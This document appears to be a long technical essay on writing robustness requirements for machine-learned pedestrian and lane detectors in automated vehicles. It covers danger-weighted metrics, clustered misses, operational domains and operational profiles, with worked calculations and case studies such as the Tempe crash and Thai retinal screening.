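A synthetic test is most informative when it alters images in the same way that real conditions do. If a car's camera compresses its images before the detector sees them, a tester can apply the same compression to stored photographs and measure the real effect. Simulated sensor noise is nearly as realistic if the tester copies the noise of the actual camera. Fog is much harder to simulate because its effect depends on the light and the distance to each object.

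Synthetic tests are also good for finding problems. A developer can increase the fog step by step, note where recall starts to fall, and then collect real images around that point. A simulator can run a thousand combinations of sun, rain and obstruction to find the few worth testing on a track. A false alarm in these uses wastes some time but doesn't put an unsafe detector on the road.

A pass is weaker evidence. A recall of 95% in software fog doesn't justify a claim of 95% in real fog, because even a strong correlation shows only that the models rank similarly in both, not that their recall drops by the same amount. To use the synthetic score as a substitute for a real-fog score, a developer would have to test several detectors on both kinds of image and show that the synthetic score predicts real-fog performance better than the clear-weather score does. The developer would have to repeat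 this for each task and condition, since the segmentation study found different results for snow and fog.

This check doesn't need many real images if the expected effect is large. With 100 pedestrians in real fog, a measured recall of 90% has a margin of error of about six points either way. That sample is big enough to reveal a large drop like the one at night, but not to distinguish a detector that finds 90% of pedestrians from one that finds 95%.

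## What is lost when operational context is left out of the definition?

A test on foggy roads might show that a detector finds 90% of pedestrians, but not whether the other 10% were stepping in front of the car or walking along the pavement, how long the detector missed them, or whether another part of the car made up for the error. A definition of robustness that covers only the image and the model's output leaves all of this out, however realistic the images are.

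### Which pedestrian the detector misses

If a street scene contains 20 people, a detector that misses one of them has a recall of 95%. The recall is the same whether that person is on the crossing or far along the pavement.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, instead measured how much a detector's errors would change the car's driving. They trained a planner on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths from Boston and Singapore. For each moment in the next four seconds, it estimates how likely the car is to be at each position. They run it once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, then compare the results:

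score = sum over positions and times of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the probability of a position given the true objects, and q is its probability given the detected ones. Suppose a simpler planner chooses only between stopping and driving on. It gives stopping a probability of 90% when its input includes the pedestrian on the crossing, and 10% when it doesn't. A detector that misses her scores 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If the detector instead misses someone on the pavement and the planner's probabilities stay the same, it scores zero, the best possible score.

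Philion and colleagues then deleted five vehicles at a time from the true objects. The standard score for nuScenes, the driving dataset they used, stayed about the same whichever vehicles they deleted. The planner-based score got worse when the missing vehicles were close or fast. For 75 scenes where the two scores disagreed, they also asked people online which of two sets of errors was more dangerous. In 79% of the 730 responses, people agreed with the planner-based score, although some comments suggested participants had misunderstood the task.

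Weighting errors by danger can change which detector ranks first. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, weighted each car by its distance, how closely it would pass and how soon. In one scene, a missed car right next to the test vehicle had a weight of 0.98, while others that were far away and heading elsewhere had a weight of zero. They compared nine detectors, including these four variants of one lidar design:

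| Detector | Average precision | Rank | Average precision weighted by danger | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REG1.6 | 0.874 | 1 | 0.8837 | 4 |
| SSNREG | 0.872 | 2 | 0.8912 | 1 |
| REG400 | 0.870 | 3 | 0.8839 | 2 |
| REGSEC | 0.863 | 4 | 0.8838 | 3 |

The differences are tiny, and Ceccarelli and Montecchi picked these settings from those that changed the ranking most. Of the 1,500 settings they tried, between 567 and 1,425 changed the ranking in the two cases they describe, depending on how closely a box had to match the real car.

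The same researchers later found a much larger reversal in *Object criticality for safer navigation* (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2024). Of the two detectors they compared, the one with the higher average precision (0.45 versus 0.32) did worse on the planner-based score, with a median of 22.7 versus 0.99, where lower is better. They explain that the planner also uses each object's size, heading and speed, which average precision ignores. The comparison covers only ten 20-second recordings, so it is good evidence that the rankings can reverse, but not of how often they do.

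The planner-based score doesn't measure danger directly. Ceccarelli and Montecchi tried keeping every box that looked dangerous, even if the detector had little confidence in it. In one scene this recovered a bus that the detector would otherwise have missed, but the median score worsened from 22.7 to 27.3 because the planner also had to avoid many objects that didn't exist.

The direction of an error matters too. A box two metres too far away has the same position error as one two metres too close, but the first makes the car brake later. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that penalises boxes that are too far away or leave part of the object uncovered. In the group's earlier simulations, this score had an absolute correlation of 0.93 with the collision rate, compared with 0.70 for average precision.

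Liao and colleagues also retrained a complete driving model to place more weight on the nearest part of each object. Its standard detection score fell from 52.4% to 51.5%, but the collision rate of its planned paths fell from 0.111% to 0.078%. A developer choosing by the standard score would have picked the version with more collisions. The paths were tested against recorded traffic, so the result doesn't establish how many real crashes the change would prevent.

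Scores that weight errors by their consequences sometimes agree with ordinary ones. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) found that its safety score mostly followed average precision across three image detectors. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) uses a simpler measure that counts only visible objects that significantly affect the car's plan.

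### Ten misses in a row

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of images. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all of the next ten images is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If misses always come in long runs, the chance can be as high as 5%, even though the miss rate per image is the same.

Fog can make a detector's misses cluster. Suppose 5% of images are foggy, and the detector misses the pedestrian in 81% of foggy images and 1% of clear ones. Its average miss rate is 5%. In fog, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.81¹⁰, or 12%, so the overall chance is about 0.6%. That is roughly 60 billion times what it would be if each image had an independent 5% chance of a miss.

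This calculation still assumes that misses within the fog are independent, which is unlikely. The fog, the angle of the sun and the pedestrian's coat hardly change from one image to the next, so whatever caused one miss will probably cause another. Random sensor noise is different in every image, so a noise test mainly covers the kind of error least likely to persist.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate how hard a car would have to brake because of an error. For a pedestrian who is not moving towards or away from the car, their formula becomes:

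braking = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

Here v is the car's speed, R is the distance to the pedestrian and t is the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. Applied to the crossing example, with a car at 60 km/h that should have detected someone at 50 metres, it gives these results:

| Length of the miss | Distance left | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 m | 3.1 m/s² |
| 10 images (0.33 s) | 44 m | 3.5 m/s² |
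| 30 images (1 s) | 33 m | 4.9 m/s² |
| 60 images (2 s) | 17 m | 11.9 m/s² |

Ten misses in a row at this distance make the stop only slightly harder. After 60, the car can't stop in time, because it would have to brake harder than 10 m/s², which Kaul and colleagues take as the limit of emergency braking. If the person steps out at 20 metres, far fewer misses would cause a collision.

Kaul and colleagues found long-lasting errors in recordings of real traffic. One detector missed a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. In another recording, a tracker reported an object that didn't exist for 19 seconds. Avoiding it would never have required braking harder than 1.6 m/s², but over the whole period the unnecessary braking added up to a loss of 26 km/h.

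Most errors, 65% to 93%, fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues chose for a critical error. They recommend using the method to find failures worth examining, not to replace tests in which the car reacts to what it detects. Ordinary detection scores would not reveal these long errors because, as *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (2024) points out, they generally ignore how an object's boxes relate from one image to the next.

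### People and objects that the stored images don't contain

A program that adds blur or fog to stored photographs can test a perception model only on the people and objects already in them. It can blur a walking man, but it can't put him in a wheelchair, give him an umbrella or hide half of him behind a van.

Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair. A test set of 1,000 photographs, each showing one randomly chosen pedestrian, has a 37% chance of containing no wheelchair users. Applying the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in ImageNet-C would produce 75,000 images, but the chance that none of them shows a wheelchair user would still be 37%.

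Image-editing software could add an umbrella or a van, but someone would then have to check the labels, and the standard corruption tests don't include such edits.

In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from a crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The software's design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside marked crossings. Testing it on altered photographs of people at marked crossings would not have covered this case.

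### What the rest of the system does with an error

The Tempe crash also shows how software can make a perception error worse. The car's software kept changing its classification of the woman, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path correctly. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, explain that decision-making software has to treat perception output as true because it has nothing to check that output against. At the crossing, by contrast, the next component filters out isolated misses.

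Adding a second sensor can reduce errors or increase them, depending on how engineers combine the two. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 5% of pedestrians, and their misses are independent. If the car brakes when either sensor detects someone, it misses 0.25% of pedestrians. If it brakes only when both do, as SMIRK does, it misses 9.75%, but it also avoids many false alarms. If heavy rain affects both sensors, the first design could miss up to 5%.

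Liao and colleagues combined a car's lidar with lidar mounted beside the road. For objects visible from the car, this raised the detection score from 57% to 67%. When they used a score that penalised boxes placed too far from the car, the rise was only from 55.1% to 55.8%. With the roadside lidar, the system was better at finding objects but tended to place them slightly too far away.

Accuracy in one part of a system can be a poor guide to how well the car drives. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), one system planned paths that were among the closest to those of human drivers, but it had the second-worst driving score in simulation. Across eight systems, a score that also included collisions and progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with simulated driving performance. The study concerns planning rather than perception, but a detector is one step further removed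 from the driving, because its output goes through planning first.

Engineers can also start from the risk to the whole system and work back to the model. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) does this for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign. The chance of missing the sign must be below 2 in 10,000 each time the aircraft taxis. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six of them. From these figures, Pai derives a 10% limit on the miss rate per image.

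If misses are independent, a 10% limit on the detector's miss rate per image is more than strict enough, because the chance of seven or more misses in 12 images is about 5 in 100,000. But if the detector either finds the sign in all 12 images or misses it in all of them, the system fails 10% of the time, which is 500 times the allowed rate.

Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent and says testers must check the finished component on realistic sequences. That check is essential, because a supplier given only the 10% limit could meet it and still deliver an unsafe component. The lane-keeping requirements described earlier depend on a similar assumption about how errors cluster.

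Engineers who consider only faults can also miss a component's effect on safety. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that decides whether a road is suitable for hands-off driving. Its analysis under ISO 26262, the standard for faults, put the function below the levels that require special safety measures, because the driver is still responsible. But if the software wrongly accepts a road, the driver may let go of the wheel when the car needs steering. The paper's analysis under ISO 21448, the standard for functions that aren't good enough for the situation, identified this as a hazard that could cause severe injuries.

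### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examines a Google system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The study covers 11 clinics in Thailand. The system had performed at about the level of specialists in earlier tests on stored images. In its first six months in the clinics, it processed 1,838 images and rejected 21% of them as too poor in quality to assess.

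Lighting was one of the main reasons the system rejected images. The patient's pupils need to be wide open for a good photograph, but only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected images they thought were readable. Patients whose images it rejected could have to travel to a specialist elsewhere, which might mean a day off work. Slow internet connections also caused delays.

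The effect on patients depends on how the rejections cluster, as the effect on a car depends on how misses cluster. If each patient had one photograph of each eye, a 21% rejection rate could affect from 21% of patients, if both photographs always failed together, to 42%, if they never did.

The study shows that a clinic can't work out from accuracy on usable images how many patients will get an answer. It doesn't show that the system missed more disease in the clinics. Rejecting a poor image can be the safe choice, and under the ISO/IEC draft described earlier, a robust system could hand difficult cases to a person. A better definition of robustness would not have fixed the clinics' lighting or slow internet, but it might have prompted the developers to test the system with photographs from ordinary clinics and set a limit on the rejection rate.

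### Tesla's driver assistance in reduced visibility

In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began investigating Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, which steers, brakes and accelerates but requires the driver to supervise at all times. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles and followed four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

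In March 2026, the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall, and extended it to about 3.2 million vehicles. It is examining whether the software detects when its cameras can no longer see well enough and warns the driver in time.

The safety of a driver-assistance system depends on more than how many objects its cameras detect in poor visibility. A system that detects little in glare may still be acceptable if it warns the driver early enough, while one that detects somewhat more but gives no warning may be more dangerous. A corruption test that scores only the detector's output can't distinguish between them. How early the warning must come also depends on the car's speed and whether the driver is paying attention.

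The investigation does not establish that the software caused the crashes, that Tesla used a narrow definition of robustness, or that a broader one would have prevented them. The choice of sensors, the warnings, the drivers' behaviour and the decision to allow the software to operate in such conditions could all have contributed. Calculating a crash rate from the number of crashes would also require knowing how far the cars drove in similar conditions.

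### Should a component test depend on context?

Suppliers have a good reason to test a detector without reference to a particular vehicle, because they may sell the same detector for a city taxi, a motorway lorry and a delivery robot, and they can't repeat every test for every buyer. Tests that depend on the rest of the system are harder to reuse. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) points out that planner-based scores change with the planner, so developers should only compare scores that come from the same planner. They also have to check that the planner is good enough.

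This argument holds when the supplier reports detailed measurements and each buyer decides which errors matter. For instance, the supplier could report recall separately for each distance, level of visibility and degree of obstruction, along with the length of each run of misses. The argument also holds for properties that every buyer needs, such as getting the same outputs after moving the software to a new chip.

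A single score can hide which detector suits a particular use. Suppose detector X finds 99% of pedestrians within 30 metres and 85% of those farther away, while detector Y finds 93% and 97%. On a test set with equal numbers of near and distant pedestrians, Y averages 95% and X averages 92%. Y is the better choice for a lorry, which needs a long distance to stop. A delivery robot moves at walking pace and can ignore distant pedestrians for longer, so X suits it better, but the robot's maker can't tell this from the averages.

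Even detailed measurements apply only to the conditions that the supplier tested. Pai describes work on pedestrian detection that uses a kind of contract, which guarantees a level of performance as long as the component's inputs meet stated assumptions. A buyer can rely on the supplier's results without repeating the tests if those assumptions hold on the buyer's roads. If the supplier tested only in daylight, the taxi company still has to test the detector at night.

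## How can operational context be written into a robustness requirement?

A buyer such as the taxi company can rely on a supplier's tests only if the requirement names the conditions the tests cover. Earlier guidance from safety researchers at the University of York puts these conditions in a separate robustness requirement, while their 2025 papers attach them to each performance requirement.

### Performance and robustness as separate requirements

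Developers who follow AMLAS, the York guidance on assuring machine learning, start from the safety requirements of the whole system, its environment and its architecture. They work out what the perception component must do and translate that into requirements for the model. According to Hawkins and colleagues, these "shall always include requirements for performance and robustness". In their examples, the performance requirements have numbers, such as locating a feature to within 5 pixels, but the robustness requirements have none. One requires the component to recognise a person whatever the person's pose.

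Gauerhof and colleagues split the crossing requirements in the same way. They gave numbers for performance, but for robustness they wrote only "perform as required". To make the robustness requirements usable, they turned them into requirements for the data. Five of these concern completeness, and each requires a "sufficient range" of something, such as weather or distances, without specifying how much is sufficient. They couldn't assess the robustness requirements because their images came from five locations, mostly from one, and they had neither images from cameras degraded by wear nor a validated way to simulate it.

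Some of the images had snow in them. The average miss rate for small, fully visible pedestrians was 39% in these images and 47% in the whole set. But the snow was lying on the ground, not falling, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would work in a snowstorm. A requirement that just lists "snow" as a condition would leave it unclear whether the detector has to work in falling snow.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), a later description of AMLAS, lists the conditions. In its example, a detector must find stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of images. The paper translates this and two related requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for the model. The robustness requirement is for the model to keep this score across a table of conditions, with four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three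 each of ambient light, obscuration and damage.

This is much closer to something a tester could use, but the table allows 1,728 combinations (4³ × 3³). The requirement doesn't specify whether the model must score 0.90 in every combination, on average, or only when one condition changes at a time, which would take just 16 tests. It also doesn't define "medium" rain.

Some of this vagueness is hard to avoid in guidance meant for hospitals and aircraft as well as cars. Borg and colleagues, who applied AMLAS to the SMIRK braking system, note that each project still has to settle many details. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, describe how AMLAS fits into a wider set of York methods and concede that the approach is not precise about how much evidence a safety case needs.

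### Tying each requirement to a set of conditions

In their position paper on camera degradation, Shahbeigi and colleagues propose that each performance requirement name a partial operational domain (POD), a bounded part of the conditions in which the system will work. The requirement must hold throughout that POD, and the PODs together should cover the whole intended context.

To find the PODs, they start with an earlier list of thirty "noise factors", which can degrade a camera's output. They leave out factors that only slow the camera down or make it lose images, and give 22 factors two or three states each. A grid then lists the combinations of states within each group of factors.

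| Group | Examples | Situations in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Piece-to-piece variation | Misaligned sensor, impure lens | 72 |
| Change over time | Ageing electronics, vibrating mount | 36 |
| Usage | Scratches, obstructions, an impact | 108 |
| Environment | Extreme temperature, low light | 12 |
| System interaction | Windscreen distortion, unstable power | 24 |

The environment grid, for example, has two states for sensor saturation, three for temperature and two for low light, which gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 situations.

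Shahbeigi and colleagues then extend the crossing requirement. The detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing from 50 metres "under all conditions defined in" POD 1, the first row of the usage grid, in which nothing is wrong with the camera. Their example therefore doesn't yet require robustness to degradation. The other rows, up to row 108, would add that. In row 108, the camera is out of place, dirty, badly scratched and largely blocked after an impact. No detector is likely to find people at 50 metres in that state, so a developer would have to set a lower level of performance for that row or require the car to stop driving itself.

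The states also need better definitions, because the current ones depend on how well the AI performs. "Low" scratching is defined as a level the AI can tolerate, and "high" scratching as a level that impairs object detection. A requirement to work with "low" scratching is therefore met by definition, and a requirement to work normally with "high" scratching contradicts itself. A physical measure, such as the share of the lens that the scratches cover, would avoid this.

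### Eighty million situations

The five grids contain 252 situations if testers take one group at a time. But a camera can have a scratched lens, an ageing sensor and poor light all at once. Combining the grids gives 72 × 36 × 108 × 12 × 24, or about 80.6 million situations.

Ruling out impossible combinations doesn't help much. The usage grid would have 144 rows without exclusions, and excluding impacts that leave the camera in place gives the published 108. The paper also links scratches to obstructions, and the car's dynamic settings to a misplaced camera, but the grid still includes rows with one and not the other. If these links were strict rules, the usage grid would have 70 rows and the total would still be about 52 million. They probably shouldn't be, because a lens can be scratched without being blocked.

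Each situation also needs more than one image. To show with 95% confidence that a detector finds at least 95% of pedestrians in a situation, a tester needs 59 independent pedestrians, and the detector must find them all. Testing at this level takes about 15,000 pedestrians for the 252 situations and 4.8 billion for all the combinations.

Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the choice of the most critical PODs to future work. Software testers often cover every pair of states instead of every full combination. The 22 factors have about 1,300 such pairs, and each test covers 231 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests could include them all. These tests would catch a detector that fails when the lens is scratched and the light is low, but they could miss a failure that needs three conditions at once.

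The 80.6 million situations cover only the camera. The 22 factors don't include fog, rain or the pedestrian's clothing, and the paper also excludes reflections that make an object appear twice. It leaves out lost images too, although a camera that loses ten images in a row has the same effect on the car as a detector that misses someone ten times in a row. The camera would need its own requirement for lost images.

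The paper proposes a method but doesn't test it. It uses expert opinion only to illustrate the process, and no detector has been evaluated with it. Its main contribution is the form of the requirement, which prevents good results in one POD from hiding bad results in another. For example, a separate POD for half-visible pedestrians at the edge of the image would have settled whether SMIRK's limit on misses applied to them.

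### From a lane departure to a limit on the model

The camera paper doesn't explain how to choose the level of performance for a POD. Shahbeigi and colleagues try to do this in their lane-centring case study, in which software keeps a car in the middle of its lane on a US highway at 31 metres per second, or about 112 km/h. The car is 1.8 metres wide and the lane is 3.7 metres wide, so a centred car has 0.95 metres of space on each side.

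They work down from the hazard in four steps:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | The chance of leaving the safe part of the road is below 1 in 100 million per hour |
| Perception | The estimated sideways position is not wrong by more than 0.66 m for more than 143 images in a row, and the software relies on old detections for at most 0.94 seconds |
| Lane-detection component | Separate limits apply to position errors, false markings, missed markings and runs of images without a detection |
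| Model | Accuracy is at least 0.889, recall is above 0.910, precision is above 0.995 and mean squared position error is below "0.66 m" |

They write the component's requirement using a template with a slot for each part: the context, the condition, what to measure, the limit, the number of images it applies to, the allowed probability of failure and the confidence. The writer can see what is missing from the empty slots. For example, the requirement "The detector shall be robust" would leave nearly all of them empty.

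The study derives these limits for one POD. To cover the rest of the ODD, Shahbeigi and colleagues would add PODs one at a time, changing the conditions that affect the model. Their figure shows a POD with sunshine and a POD with rain merging into one that includes both. Each set of performance requirements would apply to one or more PODs.

Merging two PODs is safe when they differ in only one condition, but when they differ in two, the result can appear to cover combinations that nobody has tested. Suppose a developer tests a detector in clear weather at noon and in rain at sunset. A merged list with "clear or rain" and "noon or sunset" seems to include clear weather at sunset, an untested combination in which the sun may shine straight into the camera. The developer needs to record the tested combinations as well as the separate conditions.

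Experts also have to decide which conditions to leave out. The lane study suggests that road surface quality matters to lane detection but that air temperature may not. The camera paper includes extreme temperature because it can degrade the sensor. Both choices are reasonable, but a developer who followed the lane study's example might never test the camera at high temperatures.

### Does the lane derivation hold up?

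Shahbeigi and colleagues derive a required accuracy of 0.973 but adopt 0.889, and they give no calculation that connects the two. The 0.973 figure, which allows errors on 2.7% of images, relies on their assumption that errors become 5% more likely with each further image in a run. If the error probability starts at 2.7% and is multiplied by 1.05 each time, the probability of 143 wrong images in a row does match their target of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. But the "probability" of an error on a single image exceeds 1 after about 75 images and is above 27 by the last.

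If the probability is capped at 1, the same assumptions allow the model to be wrong on about 24% of images at the start of a run, so the adopted limit of 11.1% would be stricter than necessary. But if errors become 20% more likely with each image instead of 5%, the allowed rate falls to about 7%, and 11.1% is too lenient. The study doesn't measure how quickly errors become more likely, so it can't show which case applies.

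The target may also be too lenient. The perception requirement allows 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, but the calculation for the model applies its target to a run of 143 images. The study treats 0.94 seconds as 94 images, so the camera seems to take 100 images a second, or about 2,500 separate runs an hour. If each run had a 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ chance of failure, the hourly rate would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, more than 300 times the perception limit.

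The limits on recall and precision are derived from two figures that rest on inconsistent assumptions. The first is the 2.7%, which assumes that errors cluster. The second is a limit of 79.8% on images without a detection, which gives the right probability for 94 images in a row only if the images are independent. The limits on recall and precision also don't guarantee the 2.7%. On a road where every image shows lane markings, a model with a recall of 91% is wrong on at least 9% of images, which is within the adopted 11.1% but more than three times the 2.7%.

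The limit on mean squared error has the wrong unit, as noted earlier. Changing it to 0.44 square metres, which is 0.66 squared, would fix the unit, but the limit would still apply to the squared error averaged over the left and right markings. The model could place one marking 0.93 metres from its true position and still pass if it placed the other perfectly.

These faults affect the numbers more than the method. Readers can find them because the study shows where most of its limits come from, but they can rarely find such faults when experts set a requirement from experience. A developer could reuse the chain from hazard to model, but would have to recalculate every limit using measured data on how errors cluster.

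### Starting from failures

*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) starts from failures, whereas the York methods start from a list of conditions. Its framework, REAL, treats a requirement as a claim that a system meets a goal under stated assumptions about the world. Software searches a simulator for situations in which the claim is false. For each failure, engineers decide whether the system should handle the situation. They can then change the system, make the goal more precise or narrow the assumptions.

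They tried this on a simulated automatic braking system with a widely used pedestrian detector, YOLOv5. The detector was unreliable in the first 25 runs, so they varied one or two conditions at a time, including the pedestrian's size, distance and clothing. The system consistently failed to brake for children, while its detection of adults was fairly stable. At the simulator's 50% fog setting, it missed every child and sometimes detected adults late.

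| Change to the system | Result |
|---|---|
| A larger version of the detector | Average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked too late at short distances |
| Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Collisions in the failing scenarios fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather, and successful braking in fog rose from 0% to 100% |
| Further training on 50 examples of failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures continued |
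| Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |

The tests used few runs. Two collisions in 25 runs are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 26%. The first fog test used five runs for each type of pedestrian. If the retest did too, five successes would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%. The 1,000 examples of children came from the same simulator that the team used for testing, so the detector may have learned what simulated children look like.

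Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the larger detector's late braking to its longer processing time, which rose from 5.6 to 7.2 milliseconds per image. At 60 km/h, a car travels less than 3 centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds, so the delay is unlikely to be the full explanation.

By its own account, the study involved no real stakeholders and didn't compare REAL with another way of writing requirements. It is still a useful demonstration of what a list of camera faults would miss. A child's height isn't a fault in the camera, so it would not appear in any of the five York grids. A search for failures could also help with the prioritisation problem, because testers could start with the PODs in which the simulated car fails. But the search can vary only what its designers have described. The scenarios in this experiment contained no dogs, so the search could not find a failure caused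 by a dog running into the road.

Engineers must be allowed to narrow the assumptions after a failure, but this is risky. If a car can't see in thick fog, the developer can exclude thick fog from the ODD, provided the car then doesn't drive itself in it. The developer can't exclude children in the same way if the car fails to detect them, because a car on a British street can't avoid places where there are children. If a condition is removed from the requirement, the car should therefore not be allowed to drive itself in that condition.

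### Rewriting "the detector shall be robust"

The testable requirement below combines these ideas for the crossing. Its distances and its limit on misses come from Gauerhof and colleagues, and its other numbers are illustrative.

In daylight on British roads, the car approaches a crossing at up to 60 km/h. While it covers the last 10 metres before the point 50 metres from the crossing, the detector shall meet these limits:

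1. It misses a pedestrian who is on the crossing or within a metre of it in no more than one of any five consecutive images.
2. It places each detected pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their true position.
3. If nobody is there, it doesn't report a pedestrian in two consecutive images.

At least 99% of approaches shall meet the limits, with 95% confidence. This applies separately to adults, children and wheelchair users, to empty crossings, and to each of these PODs:

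- A: clear weather and a clean, undamaged camera
- B: fog with visibility of at least 100 metres, and the same camera
- C: rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour, and the same camera
- D: clear weather, with scratches on up to 2% of the lens
- E: the fog of B with the scratches of D

At 60 km/h, a vehicle covers the 10 metres in 0.6 seconds, which is long enough for 18 images. The first limit rules out two misses in a row, which the next component wouldn't filter out. The third limit covers false alarms, because Gauerhof and colleagues did not study unnecessary stops.

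A detector with no failures needs 299 independent approaches for each group in each POD to pass, because a detector with a true pass rate of 99% would complete that many without a failure only 5% of the time. With three groups of pedestrians, empty crossings and five PODs, that makes 5,980 approaches. Testing the groups separately takes more approaches, but in a combined test where children made up only 0.5% of the approaches, a detector could miss every child and still pass.

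Engineers can calculate only some of these numbers:

| Part | Where it comes from | Is it still a judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 metres | The speed and a comfortable rate of braking | Partly, because someone chooses what is comfortable and how much margin to add |
| One miss in five images | The design of the next component and the available computing power | Mostly not, but it has to change if the design changes |
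| 50 centimetres, and one metre from the crossing | Assumptions about a safe margin and about who intends to cross | Yes |
| The groups of pedestrians | Who uses the crossing and whom the detector tends to miss | Yes, although tests can reveal a missing group |
| PODs A to E | The ODD and the list of camera faults | Yes, although tests can show which conditions matter most |
| 99% of approaches | The risk that people are willing to accept | Yes |
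| 95% confidence | Convention | Yes |
| 299 approaches | The two percentages above | No |

The 99% figure is the hardest to justify. A failed approach doesn't necessarily end in a collision, because the detector gets more chances as the car comes closer and the car can brake harder. To find out how often a failure at 50 metres leads to a collision, the developer would have to test the whole car, as the lane study tried to do on paper. A stricter limit also requires more testing. Raising 99% to 99.9% increases the number of approaches needed for each group in each POD from 299 to 2,995.

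Of the two test teams described at the start, only the one at the foggy crossing would have tested this requirement. The failure there counts if visibility that morning was at least 100 metres, but a single failure doesn't decide the result, because up to 1% of approaches may fail.

The five PODs don't cover all of the original ODD of daylight and variable weather, because they leave out thicker fog, snow and a low sun in front of the car. For each missing condition, the developer has to add a POD or remove the condition from the ODD. If the developer removes it, they have to add a requirement that the car recognise that condition and safely stop driving itself. It is also unclear whether any such list of PODs can be complete.

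## How far can operating conditions be specified and their frequency measured?

Even a complete list of PODs wouldn't give the detector's overall failure rate, because it wouldn't specify how often the car meets each condition. Engineers call that set of frequencies the operational profile. Testing against one is established practice for conventional software but much harder for a component whose input is a camera image.

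### One detector, two mixes of conditions

Suppose a detector fails on 0.1% of inputs on a clear day, 1% in rain, and 20% when a low sun shines on a wet road. The table gives its overall failure rate for two invented operational profiles.

| Condition | Failure rate | Share of inputs, profile 1 | Failures | Share of inputs, profile 2 | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% | 81% | 0.08% |
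| Rain | 1% | 9% | 0.09% | 9% | 0.09% |
| Low sun on a wet road | 20% | 1% | 0.20% | 10% | 2.00% |
| Overall | | 100% | 0.38% | 100% | 2.17% |

The same model fails nearly six times as often under the second profile. Even under the first, low sun on a wet road accounts for more than half of the failures.

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) makes the same point about language models, and adds that automated vehicles need probabilities within an ODD as well as a list of scenarios. It cites a model that scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. The expected score is 87% for a user whose tasks are 90% like the first test and 10% like the second, and 59% if those proportions are reversed.

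If a requirement sets a separate failure limit for each condition, checking it doesn't require knowing how often each condition occurs. A detector that fails on at most 1% of inputs in every listed condition fails on at most 1% overall, whatever the mix of those conditions. But the detector in the table can't meet that limit in low sun. Its developer has to know the frequencies to argue that low sun is rare enough to accept the higher failure rate, or to calculate the total risk.

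The developer also has to decide what counts as one input. A car at 10 km/h takes six times as many images per metre as a car at 60 km/h, so a profile that counts images gives much more weight to traffic jams than one that counts approaches to a crossing.

### From local robustness to an overall failure rate

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use the same kind of weighted sum with much smaller categories. Their group includes Zhao, who argued for probabilistic robustness. They divide all possible inputs into cells, each containing images that differ only slightly in their pixel values, and calculate:

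λ = sum over all cells i of Opᵢ × λᵢ

Here λ is the probability that the model misclassifies the next random input, Opᵢ is the probability that the input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the failure rate within that cell. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the smallest distance between inputs with different correct labels, and make the cells small enough that each should contain only one correct label.
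2. Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell from a collection of data, treating inputs similar to many recorded ones as common.
3. Draw random inputs from each cell and count how many the model gets wrong. This is probabilistic robustness, measured against the correct label.
4. Multiply each failure rate by its frequency, add the results, and calculate an upper confidence limit.

They first tried this on artificial points in a square, divided into 62,500 cells. The failure rate was 0.30% when every cell counted equally and 0.49% when they weighted the cells by frequency. The classifier made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the two classes, where points were also most common.

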